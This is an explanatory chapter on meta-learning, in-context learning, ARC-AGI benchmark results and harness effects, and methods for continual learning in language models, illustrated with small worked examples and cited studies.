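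The networks in these experiments all consisted of language models with broad abilities, so their results provide little evidence for or against the stronger claim that narrow systems can form a general one. Testing that claim would require a network with no general-purpose model anywhere in it, including in the part that assigns the work, and tasks that the network's designers hadn't foreseen.

A successful network of narrow systems would need some of the same functions as a single general agent. The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies whether one machine or a thousand carry out the policy, although each machine in a network might hold only a small piece of the world model.

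## Meta-learning, or learning how to learn

Even a system that combines its abilities well will sometimes meet a task that requires a new one. Meta-learning makes new abilities quicker to acquire. The psychologist Harry Harlow described it in monkeys in 1949, in *The Formation of Learning Sets*. He gave them several hundred problems, each with two objects, one of which always had food under it. At first the monkeys took many tries to learn which object was right. By the end they nearly always chose correctly from the second try onwards, having seen the result of the first. They can't have memorised the answers, because every problem used new objects.

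Meta-learning has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the system learns one task from its experience with that task. The outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts something that the inner loop uses, such as its starting point or its learning rule. Let φ stand for whatever the outer loop adjusts, D for the system's experience with a task T, and L for the loss, a number that measures error on that task. The outer loop looks for the φ that minimises

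average over tasks T of L( Learn(φ, D) )

where Learn(φ, D) is the system as it stands at the end of the inner loop. The outer loop therefore judges φ by how well the system does after learning, and poor performance beforehand costs nothing.

Multi-task training, transfer and continual learning also involve multiple tasks, but they differ from meta-learning. Multi-task training aims for good performance on the tasks being trained. A network trained to operate the lifts in a hundred buildings meets that goal if it works well in those buildings, however long it would take to learn the lift in another one. Transfer is any benefit that earlier learning brings to later learning, whether or not anyone trained for it, as when data from other robots improved PaLM-E's planning. Continual learning means gaining new skills while keeping old ones. Meta-learning doesn't require that retention, so Harlow's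 monkeys could forget each pair of objects as soon as the problem was over and still be excellent meta-learners.

### Learning a good starting point

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) use the outer loop to choose a network's initial weights. Their method, MAML, trains the network in the inner loop by ordinary gradient descent, which subtracts the slope of the loss times a step size from each weight.

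A network with a single weight, x, is enough to show what this does. It may be given either of two tasks. The gentle task has the loss ½x², which is minimized at x = 0. The steep task has the loss ½ · 4(x − 1)², which is minimized at x = 1, and an error of the same size produces four times the loss. The network takes one learning step of size 0.2.

Without that step, the best compromise is x = 0.8, close to the answer of the steep task. With it, the calculation changes. The slope of the gentle task is x, so a step takes the weight from x to 0.8x, a fifth of the way to the answer. The slope of the steep task is 4(x − 1), and the same step covers four-fifths of the distance. The total loss after learning is

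½(0.8x)² + 2(0.2(x − 1))² = 0.32x² + 0.08(x − 1)²

which is smallest at x = 0.2.

| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.064 |

The best starting point is close to the answer that the network learns slowly, because a single step can cover most of the distance to the other answer. The three starting points would rank in the opposite order if the network were tested before it had learned anything.

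To find 0.2, the outer loop has to account for how moving the starting point also changes the learning step. This takes a lot of computation in a large network, so Finn and colleagues also tried a shortcut that ignores the effect. The shortcut gives 0.5 in the toy example. In a standard test, a network sees one picture from each of five new categories and then has to sort further pictures into those categories. The shortcut reached 48.1% accuracy on this test, compared with 48.7% for the full method.

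The best start also depends on the step size. It is 0.64 with a step of 0.1 and 0 with a step of 0.25, because one step then solves the steep task completely. Kriuk complains about this kind of dependence, since methods that automate the choice of settings have their own settings, which a person still has to choose.

There is also some doubt about how much MAML's inner loop learns. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues froze every layer except the last during the inner loop, and accuracy on such picture tests hardly changed. The starting weights already contained most of what the network needed, and the inner loop only had to adjust the last layer to the new categories.

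### Learning with fixed weights

The inner loop can also run without changing any weights if the network can store what it learns somewhere else. A recurrent network feeds part of its output back in as input and can store what it learns in that signal.

Suppose every building has two lifts, only one of which works, and a robot makes ten trips in each building, earning 1 point per successful trip. A robot that always takes the left lift averages 5 points per building. One that switches lifts after a failure averages 9.5, since only its first trip is a guess. No fixed sequence of choices can average 9.5, because the working lift varies between buildings. But suppose a recurrent network controlling the robot receives its last action and reward as input, and an outer loop adjusts the network's weights to raise the total score over all ten trips. Training can then produce the switching strategy,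 which lets the robot learn which lift works in each new building without further changes to its weights. Jane Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks in this way on slot machines with unknown odds, among other problems.

A transformer can learn a task from examples in its context window, which is called in-context learning. In 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could perform many tasks after reading a few examples of them in its prompt. Its accuracy tended to rise with the number of examples, and larger models gained more from them. Brown and colleagues described in-context learning as a form of meta-learning in which pretraining is the outer loop and reading the prompt is the inner loop.

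OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next token, without setting up a collection of tasks or rewarding fast learning. But many documents contain something like a small task. In a glossary of an obscure dialect, the early entries show the format and some of the spelling habits, and a network that uses them will predict the later entries better. The training loss on those later tokens measures how well the network does after reading the earlier ones, which is what the outer loop of a meta-learner measures. Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that in-context learning depends heavily on the data. Transformers in their experiments developed it when items appeared in clusters and many items were rare, as in ordinary text.

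It may seem odd that a network could learn anything without changing its weights. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues show one way it can happen. Suppose the context contains two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the network has to give the output for 3. A separate model of the form y = wx, starting from w = 0 and taking one gradient step of size 0.2 on the squared errors, would reach w = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2 and predict 6. Attention can compute the same number directly. It multiplies each earlier output by how strongly its input matches the new one, here the product of the two, and adds up the results:

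0.2 × [ 2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3) ] = 6

The network has taken a learning step without storing w anywhere. Von Oswald and colleagues found that small, simplified transformers trained on such problems behave very much like this. It is much less clear whether large language models do so on ordinary text.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Some researchers doubt that in-context learning is really learning, because the model may have already learned the task in pretraining and use the examples only to identify which task the user wants. In 2021, Xie and colleagues gave a mathematical account along these lines, in which the model infers a hidden topic or format from the prompt and continues accordingly.

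The best-known evidence for this view comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave 12 language models examples with random labels, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy hardly fell, though a system that was learning the task from the examples should have done much worse.

Jerry Wei and colleagues got a different result in 2023 by reversing every label in the examples. Small models mostly ignored the reversal and went on labelling good reviews as positive. Large models tended to give the reversed labels, so they were learning how inputs and labels were paired in the examples, even where this contradicted their training. Random labels contain no consistent pairing to learn, which may be why even a capable model relies on what it learned in training when given them.

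Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to predict the outputs of linear rules from examples, and varied how many different rules appeared in training (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, 2023). Networks trained on few rules made predictions as if any new rule were one of those from training, and did badly. Above a certain number of training rules, they handled new rules about as well as a standard statistical method that assumes only a general spread of likely rules.

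These were toy problems, but they suggest that the two sides disagree about degree. Even above the threshold, the network only handles linear rules, so one could still describe it as recognising a member of a family. But the family is now too large for memorised answers to be useful, and calling the process "learning" adds little to that description. For general intelligence, the size of the family that the outer loop has produced matters most.

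### Does a general system need to learn how to learn?

The argument that general intelligence requires meta-learning is that a general system must handle an unlimited number of tasks its designers did not foresee. They cannot train it for these tasks in advance, so it must learn them itself, and quickly, because a new task seldom comes with millions of examples.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because developers can train a system for a task they did not foresee. If the training covers enough similar tasks, the new one may need hardly any learning, just as someone who has driven forty models of car does not have to learn to drive another.

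Each of Chollet's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet made every puzzle different and kept the test puzzles private, so that a system would have to learn each rule on the spot. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports this score but questions whether the benchmark measures intelligence at all.

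Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, now share part of that doubt. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer can get round the design. A model invents more puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on its own successful reasoning, repeating the cycle until it has covered millions of puzzles. The private puzzles are still new, but they now resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on the puzzles as grids of numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours, but the prompt had not mentioned them.

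Training on nearly everything can replace much of the learning a system would otherwise do on the spot. It works less well for information that does not exist at the time of training, such as the rules of a game invented next year or the fact that a lift failed this morning. A system can only learn these things afterwards. General intelligence therefore requires the ability to learn new information after training, but it requires the ability to learn new skills only to the extent that new tasks call for something far from what the training covered.

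The argument shows that the system must learn fast, not that it must learn how to learn. Somebody could write a fast learning method by hand, as with Soar's chunking. But a few examples always fit many rules (2, 4, 6, 8 can continue with 10 or with 58), so a fast learner needs suitable expectations about which rules are likely. These have to come from its designers or from earlier experience. (Humans get some of theirs from evolution, which can be seen as an outer loop.) Nobody has written down suitable expectations for a very wide range of tasks. Fast learning is thus a plausible resource requirement for general intelligence, while learning how to learn is only a practical one.

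Kriuk's complaint about human help applies to meta-learning too, because people select the tasks for the outer loop and a meta-learner learns quickly mainly on tasks that resemble them. Osmani (2026) argues in *SMGI* that, beyond learning fast, a general system must be able to revise how it represents tasks and how it judges success, with safeguards to control the revisions. This is part of his definition of general intelligence, so it is a requirement only for those who accept the definition.

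### Agents trained to adapt

DeepMind's AdA was one of two systems from 2023 that showed what a deliberately chosen outer loop could do. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, describes it as a transformer that controlled a figure in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each task had a goal and some hidden rules about what happened when objects touched. For example, two objects might vanish and a third appear. The agent got several attempts at each task and could use its record of earlier attempts. DeepMind's software could generate more than 10^40 tasks, and it kept selecting ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage.

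On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over a handful of attempts about as fast as human players did. It tried out combinations of objects and then used those that worked. But every task took place in the same kind of world with the same controls, so the result is weak evidence of how AdA would have learned anything else.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested whether a neural network can combine newly learned words as systematically as people do. A person who learns a new verb can immediately use it with words such as "twice" or "backwards", and critics had argued since the 1980s that networks can't do this reliably. They made up small languages in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. After studying 14 examples, people gave the fully systematic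 answer to new phrases 81% of the time. A small transformer trained on many thousands of such languages, with the meanings reshuffled each time, did so 82% of the time and made some of the same mistakes.

The network had learned to generalise only in the ways it had practised. It failed on standard tests that called for longer outputs or more complex sentences than any in its training. Lake and Baroni had shown that a network can combine words systematically without built-in symbolic machinery, but not that it would do so in unfamiliar ways.

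The outer loop can also produce a learning rule for other systems to use. Reinforcement learning has relied on researchers to devise the rules for revising an agent's predictions and policy after each reward. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the hand-designed rule with a second network. This network takes a stretch of an agent's experience as input and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its weights towards them. The outer loop changes the second network so that agents following its targets earn more reward. Some of the quantities that the agent learns to predict have no assigned meaning, so the outer loop can determine how they are used.

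A learning rule discovered using 57 Atari games outperformed the best hand-designed rules on those games. It also did well on sets of games not used to discover it, and a version discovered using a wider range of environments did better still. This is stronger evidence of generality than AdA's results because the rule worked outside the collection of tasks that produced it, although all the tasks were games or similar simulations. Researchers still chose the environments and designed the outer loop.

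Competitors for the ARC prizes have gone back to something closer to MAML. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on variations of the few examples that come with a puzzle before answering it. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024. High scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 took longer. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the winning 2025 score as 24%, for an NVIDIA system that combined test-time training with artificial practice puzzles. In December 2026, Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner had reached 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85%. A press release from the winning side, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same figures.

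### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test a fuller kind of learning. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by acting what the keys do, what the shapes are and what counts as winning. Each level builds on what the earlier ones required.

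The designers tried to prevent shortcuts. They avoided letters, numbers and familiar pictures. They treated two games as too similar if a program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than separate solutions. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on half of the private games.

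The score measures how quickly a player learns, counted in actions. If people need h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI scores

(h/a)²

for that level, with a cap to limit the credit for beating the human figure. Twice as many actions as a human earns 25%. The run stops at about five times the human count, so a level that the AI completes at all is worth at least about 4%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, they count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total.

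ARC Prize often states that humans solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. An individual would usually score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard conditions | With the provider's own context management |
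|---|---|---|---|
| March (rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7%, so the best models at the release were hardly getting through the tutorials. The figure for Opus 5 comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by developers of agent software. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal's news report of the foundation's results.

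With OpenAI's context management and the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6%. In that run, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes contained compact descriptions of each game's objects and rules in a shorthand it had made up.

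### Why the same model scores 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps whatever the model writes in its visible notes but discards its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness uses the same model weights but keeps that reasoning and, when the record grows too long, replaces the older part with a summary.

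OpenAI had examined the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. The harness then dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids at one character per cell, and some levels take a human 50 actions. The model was repeatedly losing its theories about the game and the observations behind them. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to a sixth. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the service that provides both features, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point to the same conclusion.

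The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize reviewed 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and attributed their failures to faulty reasoning. Given OpenAI's result, some of those failures may have come from lost memory instead, although OpenAI tested a later model.

A system that learns in context stores what it has learned about a game only in that context. A harness that deletes part of the context therefore undoes part of the inner loop, and the model must relearn what was lost, which takes effort and sometimes actions. More reasoning doesn't make up for this. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with its reasoning setting at "none" scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points higher than at maximum reasoning without the adapter. On the standard harness,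 "none" (35.2%) also beat "low" (17.5%), possibly because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

A low score on the standard harness may therefore reflect that a model is bad at writing down what it will need, rather than that it can't learn new games. Writing down what it will need is a real ability, and models evidently differ in it, since Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% under the same conditions. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. However, the adapter matches the human testers' conditions more closely in one respect, because they kept their ordinary memory from one move to the next. Scores from different harnesses shouldn't be compared directly. TNW admits that it made this mistake when it compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

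Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Researchers at Duke University designed one while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report a score of about 99%, but it is unverified, covers the easier public games, and counts the better result when a game that went badly was rerun. The people who build harnesses like these have worked out part of how to learn the games and written it down for the model.

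Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a similar criticism of Astra, that its record depends on heavy tuning of prompts. This criticism doesn't fit the Provider Adapter well, because the adapter adds general features that OpenAI also uses in its products. A better reason for caution, which also undermined the earlier puzzles, is that OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games. Whether it did can't be determined from a score. Even with such training, Astra would still have to discover the rules of a private game. The training would be an outer loop much like AdA's, and under Chollet's definition of intelligence it would count as experience and lower Astra's rating.

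ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people have to learn, and they are also short. Nothing Astra works out during a game is stored in its weights, so once the record of that game is gone, the model would have to learn the same game again from the beginning.

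## Learning that continues after deployment

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier ones. A new employee does this in her first six months. She learns where the files are, which supplier delivers late and how her manager likes reports written, and she can still do everything she could do on her first day. A language model with fixed weights might do the first day's work better than she does, but if it starts each job with an empty context window, it retains nothing from earlier jobs.

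*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets three strict conditions for continual learning. Nobody tells the system which task it faces or when the task has changed, it has one uninterrupted lifetime with no resets to undo the effects of its actions, and it learns while it works. The employee roughly meets all three. For example, nobody tells her when a supplier has become unreliable, and she can't take back an email.

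Continual learning has traditionally meant learning that happens in a training stage and changes a model's weights. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) broadens this definition to include learning that happens during use and learning stored in the software around a model. Under this definition, a model that keeps useful notes in a file is learning continually.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

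When a neural network trains on one task and then on another, it often loses its ability to do the first. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

A network with a single weight, x, shows how learning a new task can make a network forget an old one. Task A has the loss ½x², which is lowest at x = 0, and task B has the loss ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. After learning A, the network trains on B alone. Nothing in B's data holds the weight at 0, so it moves to 1 and the network forgets A.

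A developer can add a penalty for moving away from A's answer. If the penalty is as strong as B's loss, training minimises

½(x − 1)² + ½x²

which is smallest at x = 0.5. The network has learned half of B and lost half of A. With a penalty nine times as strong, the weight stops at 0.1, which preserves most of A but leaves B mostly unlearned. This is the trade-off between stability, which means keeping old knowledge, and plasticity, which means acquiring new knowledge.

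One weight can't solve both tasks, but real networks have billions of weights, and some setting of them may solve both. Ordinary training can still miss that setting. Suppose the network has a second weight, z, that affects its output only in task B, so the output is x for A and x + z for B. Setting x = 0 and z = 1 solves both tasks. But if both weights start at 0 and the network trains only on B, gradient descent changes them equally and stops when each reaches 0.5. The output is then correct for B, but for A it is 0.5 instead of 0.

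Several older remedies would work here. Replay mixes examples of A into the training on B, which leads to x = 0 and z = 1. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, penalises changes to each weight according to how much the old task depends on it, so it would protect x and leave z free to change. A developer could also freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. In a large network, many weights matter to many tasks, so it is harder to separate the weights that need protection from those that can change. Replay also requires more resources as old material accumulates.

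People suffer much less from this problem. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) note in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that the brain updates its memories and consolidates them during sleep with little damage to older ones, whereas attempts to add continual learning to language models have degraded what the models learned in their original training.

### Systems A, B and M

A machine that didn't forget still wouldn't learn by itself, because someone would have to choose what it learns from and how. This is the main complaint of Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They argue that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts, since engineers collect the data, choose the loss functions and run the stages of training in a fixed order. They propose an architecture that would do this work itself.

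Its System A learns by observation, as infants do when they pick up the sounds of their native language and as a language model does when it predicts text in pretraining. System A can learn a great deal from large amounts of data, but it cannot select what data to seek and has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations.

System B, which includes reinforcement learning, learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts and a clearly specified reward.

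Each system can compensate for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the world and predictions to plan with, so System B needn't try everything. System A can also reward System B for exploring places where System A's predictions fail. System B can turn an object over or walk round a corner, which gives System A more informative data than it would get by waiting.

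System M is a controller that switches between these ways of learning. It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty and low energy, and opens or closes connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. It doesn't process images or motor commands.

Suppose a delivery robot finds an unfamiliar panel in a lift. System A's prediction errors rise, so System M suspends the delivery and lets System B try the buttons while System A learns from the results. If a tenant walks in, System M can have System A watch the tenant instead. At night, System M disconnects the wheels and cameras and replays the day's episodes for further training, much like sleep as Dupoux and colleagues describe it.

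System M's rules stay fixed throughout the agent's life. Dupoux and colleagues admit that this may seem extreme, since people acquire new ways of learning at school. They reply that a fixed controller could still direct attention to a teacher and pass what the teacher says to the other systems, which would learn from it.

An outer loop modelled on evolution would produce all three systems. Let φ stand for an agent's "genes". At the start of its life,

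A₀, B₀, M = Init(φ)

and at each step after that,

Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁ = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

The outer loop searches for the φ that gives the best result over a lifetime. This is meta-learning with a lifetime as the inner loop. People would design only the environments and the measure of success.

A whole simulated life counts as only one data point for the outer loop, so Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points, for a total of at least trillions. They call the architecture a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away.

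Their case rests mainly on how animals and children learn, so it supports a claim about human-like intelligence better than one about all generally intelligent systems. It also supports the need for certain functions better than the need for separate components to perform them. For example, an agent in an unfamiliar place has to decide when to explore, but it may not need a separate controller for that, since DeepMind's AdA, a single transformer, did it without one.

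### Do deployed models learn "essentially nothing"?

Dupoux and colleagues say that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. This is true of most deployed models if learning means changing the weights, but not if it includes in-context learning. They suggest counting how many trials people and machines need to learn a new video game. ARC-AGI-3 measures something similar, and GPT-6 Astra's results on it show that a model can work out a new game's rules with its weights fixed.

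They mention models that adapt during use, but call these adaptations "minor variations" on a rigid system compared with a child learning a whole language. They also say that users have to adapt a deployed model themselves, through prompts or further training. Their claim would be more defensible if it said that a deployed model keeps nothing by itself once its context is gone. Developers have tried to provide that persistence from outside the network.

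### Long contexts and written notes

The simplest method is to leave all of a model's experience in its context window. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) compared this with several kinds of memory on six long tasks. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and scores higher if it uses fewer exploratory queries. A model that remembers what the tables contain should need fewer as it goes on. Halfway through, the experimenters rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

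They ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience, a gain of 25% means that experience raises its score to 55.

| What the system keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| History with automatic summaries, in a coding agent | 23.9% | 14.6% |
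| Notes written by the model | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | – | 20.2% |
| A playbook revised after each problem (ACE) | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for written notes and the playbook, but for GPT-5.4, retrieval produced about the same gain as full history, with margins of error between 6 and 9 percentage points for the two figures. Even with these gains, the systems have plenty of room for improvement. Models often held on to early mistakes after feedback showed their answers were wrong, and on an epidemiology task the best system learned almost nothing. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

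The longest task had only 90 steps, and keeping a full history becomes impractical in a longer job. If the employee's reading and conversation came to 50,000 tokens a day, 125 working days would produce 6.25 million tokens, about 49 times what fits in DeepSeek-V2's context window. The system would have to select or condense that history.

Selecting which memories to put in the prompt causes some of the same problems as changing weights. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes agents that store rules for repairing programs. A rule learned from errors at the boundaries of a range can later enter the prompt for an unrelated sorting problem, because both kinds of task share a memory.

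Catastrophic forgetting can also happen when learning is stored in text rather than weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, including GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. GEPA improved accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that improvement disappeared after it rewrote the instructions for biology questions. This forgetting is easier to repair than forgetting in the weights, because a developer can save the old instructions and restore them for financial questions. However, a person or program then has to recognise which instructions a new problem needs.

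Agents also need something to learn from. *Learning on the Job* (2026) claims that the feedback they receive in their ordinary work is enough, without any change to their weights. If so, people would no longer need to prepare training data, which is one of the jobs Dupoux and colleagues say people do for current systems.

### Frequent retraining

Developers could instead retrain the model often, perhaps every month. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested this on a small scale with four snapshots of Wikipedia taken between November 2025 and February 2026. At each update, the methods had to learn 500 facts that had changed since the last snapshot. The experimenters also tested unchanged facts. They scored answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

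One method trained the model on the new facts while keeping its output close to that of its previous version, but the score on unchanged facts still fell from about 30 to 15. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem, averaged 1.6 points above the original model and improved on changed facts without getting worse on unchanged ones. GEPA, which does not change the model's weights, reached the highest score on changed facts, 24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32 to 26.

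None of these results is good, but the test doesn't rule out frequent retraining. The methods that changed weights trained a small model only on the changed facts, while a company could mix in older material. The comparison also left out letting the model search the current Wikipedia, which would work for many changed facts without any training.

The best method also depended on the type of change. GRPO adapted well to new facts but became less accurate when predicting share prices from company filings, where the feedback was very noisy.

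### Methods that change the weights

Other researchers have tried to make updates to the weights less destructive. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer of a language model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model uses only a few for each token. When the model is trained on a new fact, their method changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact but seldom for ordinary text.

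It scores each slot by multiplying its share of the current use by

log[ (N + 1) / (n + 1) ]

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. They took N = 1,000. A slot that every batch used scores log(1) = 0, however much the new fact uses it. For a slot that only nine batches used, the logarithm is about 4.6. This is like updating z and leaving x alone in the example with two weights.

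In one experiment, researchers taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on separate questions. Its F1 score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. Changing 500 memory slots at a time reduced the fall to 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts.

An 11% loss could still matter over a long job. If the score fell by another 11% with every further thousand facts, less than a third of the original score would remain after 10,000 facts. Nobody has shown that the loss would continue at that rate, and it might level off. The model was also small, with about 1.3 billion weights before the table was added. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) later added memory layers to already pretrained models. It again found minimal forgetting, while ordinary training severely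 damaged the models' performance on school mathematics.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, in which a model produces its own training material. After reading a passage, the model writes a "self-edit", which may restate the passage in a form that is easier to learn from. A self-edit can also specify training settings, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains. Software uses the self-edit to update the model's weights and tests the result, and the model is then trained to write edits like the successful ones. SEAL therefore automates some of the work that Dupoux and colleagues say people do.

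However, performance on earlier passages gradually fell as the edits accumulated. SEAL's training did not reward the model for retaining old knowledge. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that can reject or weaken an edit if it would cause too much forgetting. This protects stability but somewhat reduces plasticity, since the model may not learn what was in a rejected edit.

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a network whose parts change at different rates. A fast part could adapt to this morning's work while a slow part preserved what had been useful for years. The paper's Hope architecture uses a range of rates instead of dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores, and the paper reports that this improves continual learning.

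The paper describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity must discard something to make room for new information. That must be true eventually, but limited capacity doesn't explain all the forgetting in these experiments. When Lin and colleagues trained every memory slot that a new fact used, the model forgot more than when they trained only the selected slots, although its capacity was the same in both cases.

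### Context and weights compared

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in context with learning by updating the weights under matched conditions. The agents used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one code library or correcting queries to one database. Each agent learned only from its own attempts and their results, and the experimenters scored its first attempts at each task before it could learn from them.

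| Average success rate | No past attempts in context | Past attempts in context |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Weights updated by GRPO | 37.0% | 51.6% |

These results use the best way of choosing which attempts to keep. Context helped much more than weight updates, and a second way of updating weights lowered the average to 27.1% when used alone. The difference between 49.4% and 51.6% could be chance, but adding GRPO raised the average under all four ways of choosing past attempts, and under one of them it helped in all 20 combinations of setting and task order.

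The two kinds of learning also affected behaviour differently. Agents with past attempts in context spent less time looking up how their surroundings worked, but they also skipped useful checks. In the database tasks, they increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking, while the agents still saved time on familiar lookups.

Mirtaheri and colleagues put only raw records of past attempts in the context. They didn't test a written instruction to run a query before submitting, which might have had the same effect as GRPO. Their result may therefore suggest, but doesn't show, that weights are better for habits and context is better for facts.

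Their best context-only agent also stopped saving new attempts once its allowance was full. It did at least as well as agents that replaced old attempts with new ones, which suggests that most of what could be learned was available early in the sequence. No sequence had more than 44 tasks, and the agent began each attempt in a fresh session, so the comparison doesn't test six months of uninterrupted work.

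### Must a general system keep learning?

Continual learning isn't part of every definition of general intelligence. Chollet's definition requires a system to acquire skills efficiently, but a system could meet it and then forget those skills. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he still scored normally on intelligence tests. He would probably have failed at the employee's job, but few people would say he lacked general intelligence.

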